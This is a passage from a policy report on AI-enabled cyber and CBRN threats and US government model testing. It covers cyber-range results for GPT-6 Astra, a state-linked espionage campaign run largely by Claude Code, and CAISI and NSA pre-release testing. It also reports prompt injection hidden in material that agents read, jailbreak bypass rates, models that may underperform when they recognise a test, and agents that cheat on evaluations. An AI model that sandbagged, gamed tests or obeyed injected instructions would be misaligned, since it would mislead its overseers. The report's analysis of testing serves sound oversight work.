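The Zero Energy results fit the second description fairly well, and Constantin reports that AISI thinks they support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models. There is less evidence for the first. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, the model looked for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. It succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top tier. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* also cites a test of building attacks, on which the model scored 100% in the original version and 39% in a version rebuilt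 with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, or some of the older ones may have been in the model's training data. Either way, a model can meet OpenAI's definition of Critical and still fail against many real systems.

### What the tests leave out

No human defenders took part in AISI's range tests. In The Last Ones, a model faced no penalty for setting off alarms that would have alerted a real security team. Zero Energy did have automated protection on its machines. Help Net Security lists other conditions that made the attack easier. AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections for technical reasons, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. A configuration error also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI described this as starting from "assumed compromise", according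 to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The test is therefore weak evidence of whether the models could have got in from outside.

In other respects the network was harder to attack than many real ones, because it had no neglected old systems and no real users who might make mistakes. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it may be more secure than many live company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. That seems reasonable, though it is an expert's judgement rather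 than a test result.

AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, so its tests show what a thief could do with a stolen model, or what a user might do after getting around the safeguards. Ordinary customers get less help. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to bypass the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who is refused can try again, although OpenAI also monitors high-risk users more closely.

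AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker. An experienced team might get better results by guiding the model, and Sperisen and colleagues' findings suggest that a novice could gain even more compared with working alone. Nobody appears to have tested either group in a controlled trial with the newest models.

### Attacks on real targets

The main documented case of misuse is a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The company said that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about thirty organisations and broken into a small number of them. It estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for a few important decisions. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy that sells cyber defence, treats the campaign as the point at which AI went from helping hackers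 to carrying out the attacks itself.

Some security researchers were unconvinced. Anthropic did not name the victims or publish the technical traces that would have let other defenders check its account and search their own networks. The figure of 80 to 90% is the share of the activity that the AI carried out, but people chose the targets and built the system that directed the model, and the campaign could not have happened without them. Anthropic reported that Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or invented login details, so the attackers had to check its work. Nobody knows how many of the thirty organisations the group could have entered without AI. The disclosure is good evidence that state-linked attackers use AI agents, but weak evidence of how much they gain from them.

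Later cases are more numerous, but few details are public. Booz Allen Hamilton says that by August 2026 suspected Chinese actors had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country. AI companies' agents also broke into outside organisations during tests in 2026, so attacking real systems does not require a skilled human operator.

The UK's NCSC has recorded a rise since September 2026 in attacks using AI tools originally meant for security testing. The attacks have led to break-ins and disrupted services, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers mostly looked for weak passwords and exposed systems, and did not need new software flaws. AI made the search faster, and a weakness that might have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes. The FBI has also warned about the speed of such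 attacks. These incidents suggest that attackers can benefit from AI well before they have a model as capable as Astra.

Better safeguards on frontier models would have stopped only some of this activity. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that the attackers used cheap open models or bought access to models from illegal resellers. In July 2026 AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capability, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. Companies may therefore be able to control who uses cyber capabilities at that level for less than a year.

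### The race between attack and repair

Models that can find flaws for attackers can also help system owners find them. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute used frontier models to look for weaknesses in its own cloud systems. Other defenders have reported significant advances in finding flaws with recent models, and some developers give defenders early access to their most capable models. Sperisen and colleagues note that tests that measure only a model's ability to attack leave out the benefit to defenders.

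Whether a software flaw favors attackers or defenders depends largely on how quickly attackers can build a working attack and how quickly defenders can install a repair. Suppose, for illustration, that a flaw becomes public, attackers need 20 days to exploit it, and a company needs 30 days to repair its systems. The company is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day and the company still needs 30, the exposure grows to 29 days. If the company can finish the repair in 12 hours, the repair is in place before the attack is ready. When an attacker discovers a flaw that nobody else knows about, systems stay exposed until someone else notices the flaw, writes a repair and installs it, so defenders do best by finding the flaw first.

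Software makers have some advantages over attackers. They have the source code, they can search it for flaws before release, and one repair can protect every customer who installs it. Over time, this might leave widely used software with fewer flaws. But AI can speed up the search for flaws more easily than the installation of repairs. A hospital has to test an update before installing it on equipment that patients depend on, and cannot always switch that equipment off. A published repair can also help attackers work out what the flaw was, which puts customers who have not yet installed it at greater risk.

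The NCSC now advises organisations to repair flaws within hours, not days. Many will find that impossible, particularly those with old industrial equipment that the maker no longer updates. The NCSC recommends replacing or disconnecting internet-facing systems that nobody can scan, repair or monitor. It also tells organisations to practise isolating and restoring their systems, which limits the damage if an attacker gets in before they repair a flaw.

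According to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, the NCSC found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways: attacks on public-facing applications, deceptive messages, misuse of valid accounts, or attacks on remote services. Deceptive messages and account misuse, such as logging in with a stolen password, often require no software flaw, so a federal programme that only helped companies find and repair flaws faster would leave attackers with other ways in. AI makes those easier to use too.

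## How the government assesses the threat

Laboratory trials and cyber ranges show what a person or an AI agent can do with a model, but not how many people want to carry out an attack, whether those people could get the materials, or how much harm they would do. A threat assessment covers all of these questions so that officials can decide, for example, whether to spend additional money on testing models or on guarding hospital radiation sources. Federal agencies assessed terrorist and state threats long before chatbots existed, and AI has changed the information used in these assessments more than the method.

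### The steps of an assessment

Procedures vary between agencies, but a full assessment has roughly six steps.

1. Choose the actors and scenarios. Nobody can study every possible attack, so analysts pick a manageable set, such as a small extremist group that tries to release a pathogen in a city, or a foreign intelligence service that tries to shut down a power grid.
2. Judge intent, capability and access to materials. Evidence of intent comes from intercepted messages, informants, propaganda and past behaviour. Capability includes skills, money and now AI models. Access matters most for nuclear weapons.
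3. Estimate how likely the actor is to make an attempt, and how likely the attempt is to succeed.
4. Estimate the harm from a successful attack, usually as a range of deaths, injuries and economic losses.
5. State confidence. US intelligence agencies keep this separate from probability. On their standard scale "likely" means 55 to 80%, but analysts may have low confidence in that judgement if it rests on a single informant.
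6. Hand the result to the people who decide, such as White House staff, agency heads and congressional committees. Analysts normally leave the choice of policy to them, because someone who already favours a measure may shade the estimate to suit it.

A simple formula combines the estimates from the third and fourth steps:

risk = probability of an attempt × probability of success × harm

The probability of success here means the chance that an attempted attack works. For rare attacks, the probability of an attempt in a given year is almost the same as the average number of attempts per year. Cyberattacks are so common that analysts have to use the average number of attempts instead of the probability.

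### An example with invented numbers

Every number in this example is invented. Suppose that small groups attempt a certain kind of biological attack once every 20 years on average, that 2% of attempts succeed, and that a successful attack kills 10,000 people. AI might encourage more groups to try, make attempts more likely to succeed, or both.

| Invented case | Attempts per year | Success rate | Deaths per successful attack | Expected deaths per year |
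|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.05 | 2% | 10,000 | 10 |
| AI doubles the attempts | 0.10 | 2% | 10,000 | 20 |
| AI raises the success rate | 0.05 | 3% | 10,000 | 15 |
| AI does both | 0.10 | 3% | 10,000 | 30 |

More attempts alone add 10 expected deaths and a higher success rate alone adds 5, but together they add 20 because the additional groups also succeed more often.

The last row assumes that the newcomers are as competent as the groups that would have tried anyway, but people who needed a chatbot's encouragement probably have less skill and money. If the newcomers succeeded only 0.5% of the time and the others 3%, the total would be 17.5 expected deaths instead of 30. An assessment that applies one average success rate to everyone could therefore exaggerate the effect of AI considerably.

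Uplift studies help estimate part of the success rate, but not the number of attempts. Evidence on attempts has to come from police investigations, intelligence and companies' records of what their users ask for, and for biological weapons there are few past cases to learn from. An analyst might be able to narrow the success rate without AI only to between 0.2% and 20%, so the first row could be anywhere from 1 to 100 expected deaths per year. Estimates of relative change are more robust, because doubling the attempts doubles the risk whatever the starting level, provided that the people making the extra attempts are as competent as the rest.

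The product also leaves out information that planners need. In the first row, ten expected deaths per year represents a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of 10,000 deaths. Hospitals could treat ten more patients per year without special preparation, but they would need stockpiles and emergency plans for a disaster that killed 10,000 people. A useful assessment therefore reports the probability and the harm separately, as well as their product.

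### The Department of Homeland Security's 2024 report

Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess how AI might affect CBRN threats. The DHS Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office issued the assessment on 29 April 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. CDO Magazine's *DHS Report Highlights AI’s Ability to Amplify Biochemical and Nuclear Threats* (2024) lists contributing experts from across DHS, the Energy Department, AI companies, universities and outside organisations that evaluate models.

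Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) quotes the office's main warning, that wide access to advanced AI may make hostile actors better at planning and carrying out CBRN attacks. The office gave no probability, so the warning could mean a small change in the risk or a very large one.

The office thought AI could help defenders as well as attackers, and that access to a laboratory was still an obstacle for an attacker. But it noted that cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers, might let someone develop weapon components unnoticed, according to Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024). ExecutiveGov's *DHS Releases Report on Impact of AI on CBRN Threats* says the office also linked the danger to existing limits in US biological and chemical security rules and their enforcement.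 This suggests that the government could reduce some of the risk without measures aimed at AI models. Developers were testing their own models, but in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare.

The recommendations included a way to report to the government without fear of prosecution and new guidelines for handling sensitive scientific data. In an interview for GZERO Media's *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat*, the head of the office, Mary Ellen Callahan, said AI would lower barriers for everyone, including people who mean harm. She said the report was also meant to increase AI's benefits.

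The report became public on 24 June 2024, eight weeks after the office issued it. FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* attributes the release to apparent suggestions from presidential advisers. Seven months later, President Trump rescinded the order that led to the report. There appears to be no public account of which recommendations the department or other agencies carried out. Two of the report's concerns have since resurfaced. NIST's November 2026 draft guidance on measuring uplift addresses the inconsistent testing, and the federal AI task force is working on a way for companies to report incidents.

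### Risk assessments for critical infrastructure

The same order told the agencies that oversee critical infrastructure to assess the risks of AI in sectors such as water, energy and banking. Nine agencies had 90 days, until January 2024, to complete their first assessments, and were supposed to repeat them every year. They had to consider attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems that the sector relies on, and ordinary failures of those systems.

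The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), GAO checked all 17 assessments, which cover 16 sectors and one subsector, against six activities that it considers the basis of a sound assessment.

| Activity | Assessments that fully carried it out, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 |
| Identify how the sector uses AI | 17 |
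| Identify potential risks, including likelihood and impact | 0 |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 |
| Match those measures to particular risks | 0 |

None of the assessments measured both likelihood and harm. Most described threats, vulnerabilities and possible impacts, but only one identified how likely the risks were. Without likelihoods, the agencies could list protective measures but had little basis for ranking them. For example, an agency that could fund only one of backup control systems and better software testing could not have used such an assessment to choose between them.

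The agencies blamed the short deadline, fast-changing technology and a lack of data. Most had also followed the department's template, which did not ask for likelihood. Precise percentages for events with no history would be made up and might be worse than none, but analysts can instead use broad ranges or rank the risks. A revised template in August 2024 allowed for rankings.

GAO found that the new template still did not fully cover likelihood or the level of risk, and recommended that the department fix this quickly. The department agreed and promised new guidance by 31 March 2025. That month, President Trump's order on state and local preparedness started a review of federal infrastructure policy, and the department says it cannot develop further sector assessments until the review is complete. In July 2026, GAO still listed the recommendation as open, with a new target date of 31 March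 2027, two years after the original. Agencies will still have to write the assessments once the guidance is issued.

### Bills that would require regular assessments

Assessments required by statute would be harder to cancel or pause than those under Biden's order. The House version of the Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act would require the Secretary of Homeland Security, in consultation with the Director of National Intelligence, to assess terrorist use of generative AI every year for five years. According to PolicySoup's *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025), each assessment would have to analyse incidents from the previous year. The assessments would cover subjects such as extremist messages, recruitment and possible weapons risks, and the department would publish a version online and keep sensitive details classified, according to Modern Action's *Contact Congress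 about H.R. 1736*.

The bill has had little opposition. A House committee approved it by 21 votes to 0, and the full House passed it by voice vote on 19 November 2025. Senators Rick Scott and Cynthia Lummis introduced a Senate version, the *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2026), on 11 June 2026. In September both bills were still with the Senate's homeland security committee, according to LegiScan's *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2026). Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes one of them first.

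The bill focuses on terrorism, so it would leave out attacks by foreign governments, which have carried out some of the most serious AI-assisted cyber operations on record. Reviewing past incidents also works better for frequent events, such as propaganda and recruitment attempts, because a year's worth of them would show a trend. A year without a biological attack would reveal very little about the chance of one.

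### The federal AI task force

The federal AI task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, is responsible for the current assessment. Its vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Trump's former AI czar, David Sacks, take part from outside government, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The NSA and the Department of Health and Human Services are also represented, according to Notizie.it's *Super Intelligence Force*.

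The task force is to examine AI risks to finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services and water, as well as biosecurity. Its report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, is also supposed to cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. Wiles can extend the task force's term or move its work to another body.

At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted its charter. This started the 120-day window, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported for Semafor, so the term runs to 12 February 2027. The members also agreed to commission a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. It will evaluate AI risk in three areas:

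- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, meaning those with both peaceful and harmful uses
- model control and accountability.

Clayton said Sacks would lead the risk study, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. The task force also set up committees on reporting and response under Michael, critical infrastructure under Kupor, and law enforcement and responsibility under Ferguson.

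The three areas largely match the dangers with the most public evidence. Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons are not listed as a separate area, though the advisers could treat them as dual-use applications. It is also unclear whether the advisers or the task force will estimate likelihoods, which GAO found missing from the sector assessments.

The same task force officials will judge the risk and recommend what to do about it, two jobs that the standard method keeps separate. They work for a president who has already rejected calls for more regulation, and they did not discuss new laws or rules at their first meeting, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) adds that the group has to reconcile fiercely divided Cabinet factions. A compromise between factions is a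 poor way to estimate a probability. However, having senior people in charge makes it more likely that someone will act on the findings. The 2024 report came from a specialist office with much less power to make other agencies act.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the task force has no durable strategy backed by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer, also a Democrat, questioned whether it would produce concrete protections.

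### Secret evidence, company data and outdated findings

Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence behind federal assessments. GAO did not reveal which sectors or agencies its individual findings concerned, because the information might be sensitive. On 3 December 2026, task force members met the companies that signed the Accord and discussed recent AI discoveries about cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. The task force members repeated the government's assessment that these discoveries do not pose "an immediate and widespread threat", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Without the supporting analysis, independent cryptographers cannot judge whether that is right or how confident the government is.

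Some of this secrecy is justified, because a detailed assessment might help an attacker or expose an informant. But secrecy can also hide doubt, as it did in October 2002, when the public version of the US intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons left out many of the classified version's caveats and did not identify the agencies that disagreed. An unclassified summary of an AI assessment could at least give the probability, the level of confidence and any dissent, and experts with security clearances could review the rest.

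The government also depends on AI companies for data. A developer can see which customers ask about pathogens, how often its filters block them and whether they try again. These records are among the few direct signs of how many people might attempt an attack, but the company decides how to search them and has commercial reasons not to find too much misuse. Kupor said the task force was considering how to verify safety claims without relying solely on what companies report, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Government testing can independently check what a model can do, but not how customers use it. An estimate based on company data would also miss anyone who runs a copy of an open-weight model.

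Even a well-founded assessment may soon be out of date. When the infrastructure agencies wrote theirs in January 2024, no AI agent could take over a simulated company network. AISI estimates that the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow by almost 80% during the task force's 120 days, so findings from the first month could be out of date by the time Trump reads them. The problem would be worse for annual reports.

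Some inputs change more slowly. The number of people a pathogen could kill and the difficulty of obtaining plutonium don't depend on the latest model release. Analysts could therefore state which AI abilities they have assumed, revise the success rate whenever a new model exceeds those abilities, and leave the harm estimates until the next full review.

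## Testing models before release, including classified tests

The federal government tests AI models before public release through two processes. Since 2024 CAISI, the testing unit at NIST, has examined models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Executive Order 14409 added the second process in June 2026. It covers only cyber capabilities, much of it is secret, and the NSA has the final say.

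### How CAISI tests a model

CAISI needs an agreement with the developer before it can test a model. Anthropic and OpenAI made the first two agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was still called the AI Safety Institute. According to the Congressional Research Service, these gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release, but did not provide for public transparency about the tests. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers to five. It had also renegotiated the two earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

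The developer then gives CAISI access to the model. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers frequently provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Testers need these as well as the ordinary version. If the ordinary version refuses a question about a pathogen, testers learn that the safeguard works, but not whether the model could answer without it. If a model answered 80% of a set of dangerous questions without safeguards and 2% with them, for example, public safety would depend on the safeguards holding.

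CAISI's staff know how to test AI models, but the unit is too small to employ specialists in every kind of weapon. A virologist can tell whether an impressive answer about a virus would help anyone in a laboratory, which a computer scientist probably can't. CAISI brings in such specialists through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). When the government set up the taskforce in November 2024, its members came from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health. They can take part in the tests and regularly give feedback. The agreements also allow tests in classified environments.

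CAISI passes its findings to the developer but has no power to make it fix anything or postpone a release. In 2025, for example, CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT agent that could have let an attacker take over the agent's computer session. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day.

Testing can continue after release, because developers update their models and users find new ways around safeguards. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. That total includes tests before and after release, so it doesn't show how many models CAISI examined in time to affect a launch.

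### Two published evaluations

In December 2024 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), both then under earlier names, published the results of a joint test of OpenAI's o1, conducted before the model's release. For the cyber part, the US testers gave o1 40 publicly available hacking challenges. It solved 18 (45%), while the best earlier model solved 14 (35%). o1 solved every challenge that any earlier model had solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them had. The institutes called the findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources. They published the findings about two weeks after OpenAI released the model, too late for any outside debate about whether to delay the release.

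Comparing a new model with older ones shows what its release would add to the tools attackers already have. But it can hide how much capability builds up over several releases. If one model scored 35% on a test and each of the next four scored ten percentage points more than the one before, every release might look like a modest step, although the score would have risen to 75%.

CAISI did the other evaluation after the models were released. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The weights were already public, so CAISI could only warn potential users. According to NIST, CAISI evaluated a newer open-weight model,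 DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026.

### Why nuclear tests are secret

A test of what an AI model knows about nuclear weapons needs questions, correct answers and a way to mark the results, all of which may be secret. US law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as classified from the moment it exists, even if a private person works it out. A well-chosen question could reveal which problems a weapon designer has to solve. The correct answers would be useful to a foreign weapons programme, and an official who publicly marked a chatbot's answer as correct would confirm a secret.

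An AI company can't properly test for nuclear risk on its own, because most of its staff lack security clearances and would struggle to tell a dangerous answer from a plausible mistake. The Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) has staff who can tell the difference and secure places to run the tests. It began testing Anthropic's Claude models for nuclear and radiological risks in 2024. The public does not know what the tests found about Claude's knowledge of weapons.

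In August 2025 Anthropic announced the one public result of this work, a classifier it had developed with the NNSA that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmful and harmless ones. The NNSA supplied a list of warning signs that distinguish work on a weapon from ordinary discussion of nuclear power, medicine or policy. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier and tested it on several hundred artificial conversations, because it did not want to share its users' real ones. The classifier sorted about 96% of them correctly, catching 94.8% of the harmful conversations and flagging none of the harmless ones.

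These figures come from a preliminary test by the company that built the classifier, which may perform differently with real users. Attempts to get help with a weapon must be extremely rare, so even a tiny rate of false alarms matters. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 out of 10 million conversations are harmful. The classifier would catch about 95 of them, but if it wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others, it would produce about 10,000 false alarms. A test on a few hundred conversations is too small to rule out a rate that low. Anthropic reported that the classifier flagged some harmless conversations after release, when events in the Middle East led more people to ask about nuclear weapons.

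Even so, the arrangement is a practical way to use classified knowledge. The NNSA keeps the details of weapon design secret, and the company gets a list it can build into its product. The same approach might work for other threats where government experts know more than they can publish.

### The classified cyber tests

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 sets out the newer process. According to the text in the Federal Register, it works as follows.

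1. The Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA) develop a classified way to measure advanced cyber capabilities. They also determine the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on passes the threshold.
3. The NSA director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others from the Defense Department as appropriate.
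4. The developer of a covered frontier model can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the planned release to trusted partners, the organisations that use the model before everyone else.

The Commerce Department, through NIST, has only a consulting role in designing the process, and the order does not mention CAISI. The agencies can share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

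The 30-day period is a maximum, and it ends when trusted partners get the model. If a company plans to give them a model on 1 March 2027, the government could receive it as early as 30 January, but the order would also allow the company to hand it over on 27 February. The government may have more time to test the model before the general public gets it. That extra time helps testers check a late finding, but by then more people have access to the model, which creates more opportunities for theft.

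There are good reasons to keep a cyber benchmark secret. If the test uses unpatched software flaws, publishing it would help attackers. A developer could also train a model on published challenges, deliberately or by collecting them from the internet, and the score would then overstate the model's ability against unfamiliar targets. If the exact threshold were public, a company might aim to score just below it.

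The order requires protection against leaks, hackers and dishonest insiders, but the Congressional Research Service points out that concentrating sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers. The process may also expose companies to more probing questions about how they designed and trained their models.

### Who tests for CBRN capability

The order's threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so testing for CBRN dangers still depends on CAISI's voluntary agreements, on the NNSA and on the developers. NIST's page about CAISI under its new name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the main subjects of the center's unclassified evaluations. The page does not list nuclear or radiological weapons, although CAISI works with the Energy Department, among other agencies.

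| Capability | Main federal tester | Federal threshold for a covered model |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CAISI for unclassified tests, the NSA for designation | Yes, classified |
| Biological and chemical | CAISI, with experts from other agencies | None |
| Nuclear and radiological | NNSA | None |

Without a threshold, a worrying result in biology does not automatically make the model a covered one or start a 30-day review, though CAISI can tell the developer and other agencies. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) recommended also considering CBRN capabilities and a model's ability to carry out AI research on its own when designating covered models. Otherwise, the government might not notice other risks until they materialise.

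The gap may be fairly small for general-purpose models, since a model that leads in hacking is often among the best at science, and federal testers with access could test both abilities. It is larger for specialised biological tools, which may have no hacking ability. A broader threshold would be harder to set, because experts still disagree about what a biology test score shows about the risk of a real attack.

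### The unpublished framework

The order gave the agencies until 1 August 2026 to design the process with developers. An official said they had met the deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The White House arranged to discuss the resulting framework with companies on 4 August (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). But it would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

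The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News, and on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). There is no sign that it has been published since. There is no public list of participating companies. The five developers with CAISI agreements are obvious candidates, but a company can have an agreement with CAISI without joining the NSA-led process. A senior official quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* said in September that the government's policy was to review every new frontier model, which suggests that the administration at least expects the leading companies to cooperate.

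Because of this expectation, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. The order rules out compulsory licensing. But in June 2026, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*, the Commerce Department made Anthropic block foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most capable models. A company that saw this might hesitate to refuse a request. Because the terms are secret, it is hard to judge how much pressure companies feel.

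### Secrecy and the NSA's two roles

Secrecy has drawn the most criticism. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* objects to having an intelligence agency evaluate the most powerful models when the public may never learn the terms or the results. It warns that this will undermine trust both in the United States and abroad. A commentator quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* says that most employees of AI companies lack security clearances, so many of the people who build the models may be unable to learn how the process works.

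Protecting the test does not require keeping the whole procedure secret. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* accepts that some technical details should be classified, but argues that the government could publish the kinds of capability that make a model covered, the standard of evidence and how the NSA director reaches a decision. Publishing these would help attackers very little. OpenAI already publishes a description of the cyber abilities it rates "Critical", and nobody can pass or cheat on a test just by reading such a description.

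A separate objection is that the NSA helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody outside the process can catch technical errors. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, to assess the evaluations. These centers are research organisations that work for the government under long-term agreements. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The government divides the work similarly when it approves cloud computing services for federal agencies.

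An extra assessor would take time and money, but the Federation of American Scientists considers this manageable because these centers already have Defense Department contracts, secure buildings and suitable staff. They also don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. They are less independent of the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors and pays for much of their work. They could probably spot a badly designed test, but they might be less willing to say publicly that the NSA had made a decision for political reasons. The proposal would still be better than having no outside check.

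### Companies that stay out

The Congressional Research Service warns that a voluntary system leaves gaps because developers can decline to take part. Meta, which has released open-weight models, was not among the five developers with CAISI agreements in May 2026, though it later signed the Accord. Foreign developers are even less likely to submit their models. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Straight Arrow News reports that the model beat the most advanced American models on some tasks, though Moonshot said it trailed the best of them overall. An American test before release would have required Moonshot's cooperation, which the company had little reason to give.

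The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, defends the voluntary approach. It says CAISI already carries out rigorous tests, and it supports a suggestion that companies share any model with materially new capabilities a few weeks before release, which would need no new law. The institute also warns that a future administration could use a compulsory checkpoint as a political weapon. That concern is reasonable, since a test that can delay a product gives officials power over its maker. But under a voluntary approach a developer can refuse, and one capable developer's refusal could matter more than the cooperation of five others, particularly if that developer publishes its model's weights.

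Some bills in Congress would require American companies to have their models tested before release, but foreign open-weight models would still go untested until they came out. The government can probably do no more about those than test them quickly after release and warn hospitals and power companies about the results.

### Whether 30 days is enough

The commentator quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* says an earlier draft of the order would have allowed 90 days. The Congressional Research Service says the shorter period may not be long enough to identify potential risks.

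Whether a month is long enough depends on the kind of test. GPT-6 Astra's median successful attack on Britain's hardest simulated network took less than two days, so testers with a network ready to use could run many attempts in a month. A month is too short to build a complicated new network or to run a laboratory trial with novices like the one that took Active Site more than a year.

The government can prepare by building tests in advance and asking for early versions of a model. The order allows this, because a developer can ask about a model still under development. But a model's abilities may change late in training, and AISI's results for Claude Mythos Preview differed between versions. A sensible procedure would be to do the slow work on an early version and repeat the most important tests on the final one.

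Companies have good reason to resist a longer review, because even a month is a long delay when competitors release models every few weeks. A longer review would also delay defenders who could use a new model to repair their systems. Reviewing every model for a fixed 90 days would impose these delays even when early results were reassuring. A shorter standard period, extended when testers find something serious, seems more sensible, but a voluntary scheme cannot guarantee the extension.

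### Tests that underestimate a model

A low score may mean that a model lacks an ability, or that the testers failed to bring it out. They may have used poor instructions, given the model too little computing time, or left out software tools that an attacker would use. They may also have made too few attempts. If an attack works in 10% of independent attempts, a tester who tries once will usually see it fail, but one who tries ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success.

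CAISI's research shows how much testing with existing attacks can understate an agent's vulnerability. In January 2025 it reported tests of an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in which attackers hid malicious instructions in material that the agent would read. The best existing attack worked 11% of the time. After the testers designed new attacks for that model, the best one worked 81% of the time.

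A model might also recognise that it is in a test and perform worse than it could. Removing its safeguards stops it from refusing but doesn't solve this. Tests can also overstate an agent's abilities, because agents sometimes cheat, for instance by finding the answer online. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that older methods check only the final result, so they can miss a serious mistake along the way (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). His example was an agent that books the right flight but does something harmful in the process. Evaluators need to read the full record of what the agent did, which takes longer than recording a pass or a fail.

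Testers can reduce the problem by trying several methods, comparing their scores with the developer's and setting the threshold somewhat below the level that worries them. They also need the developer's help, since its engineers know best how to get good results from the model. But under Executive Order 14409, a model that scores high becomes a covered model, which may delay its release, so the developer has a commercial reason not to help the government find the model's full ability.

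### The restrictions on CAISI

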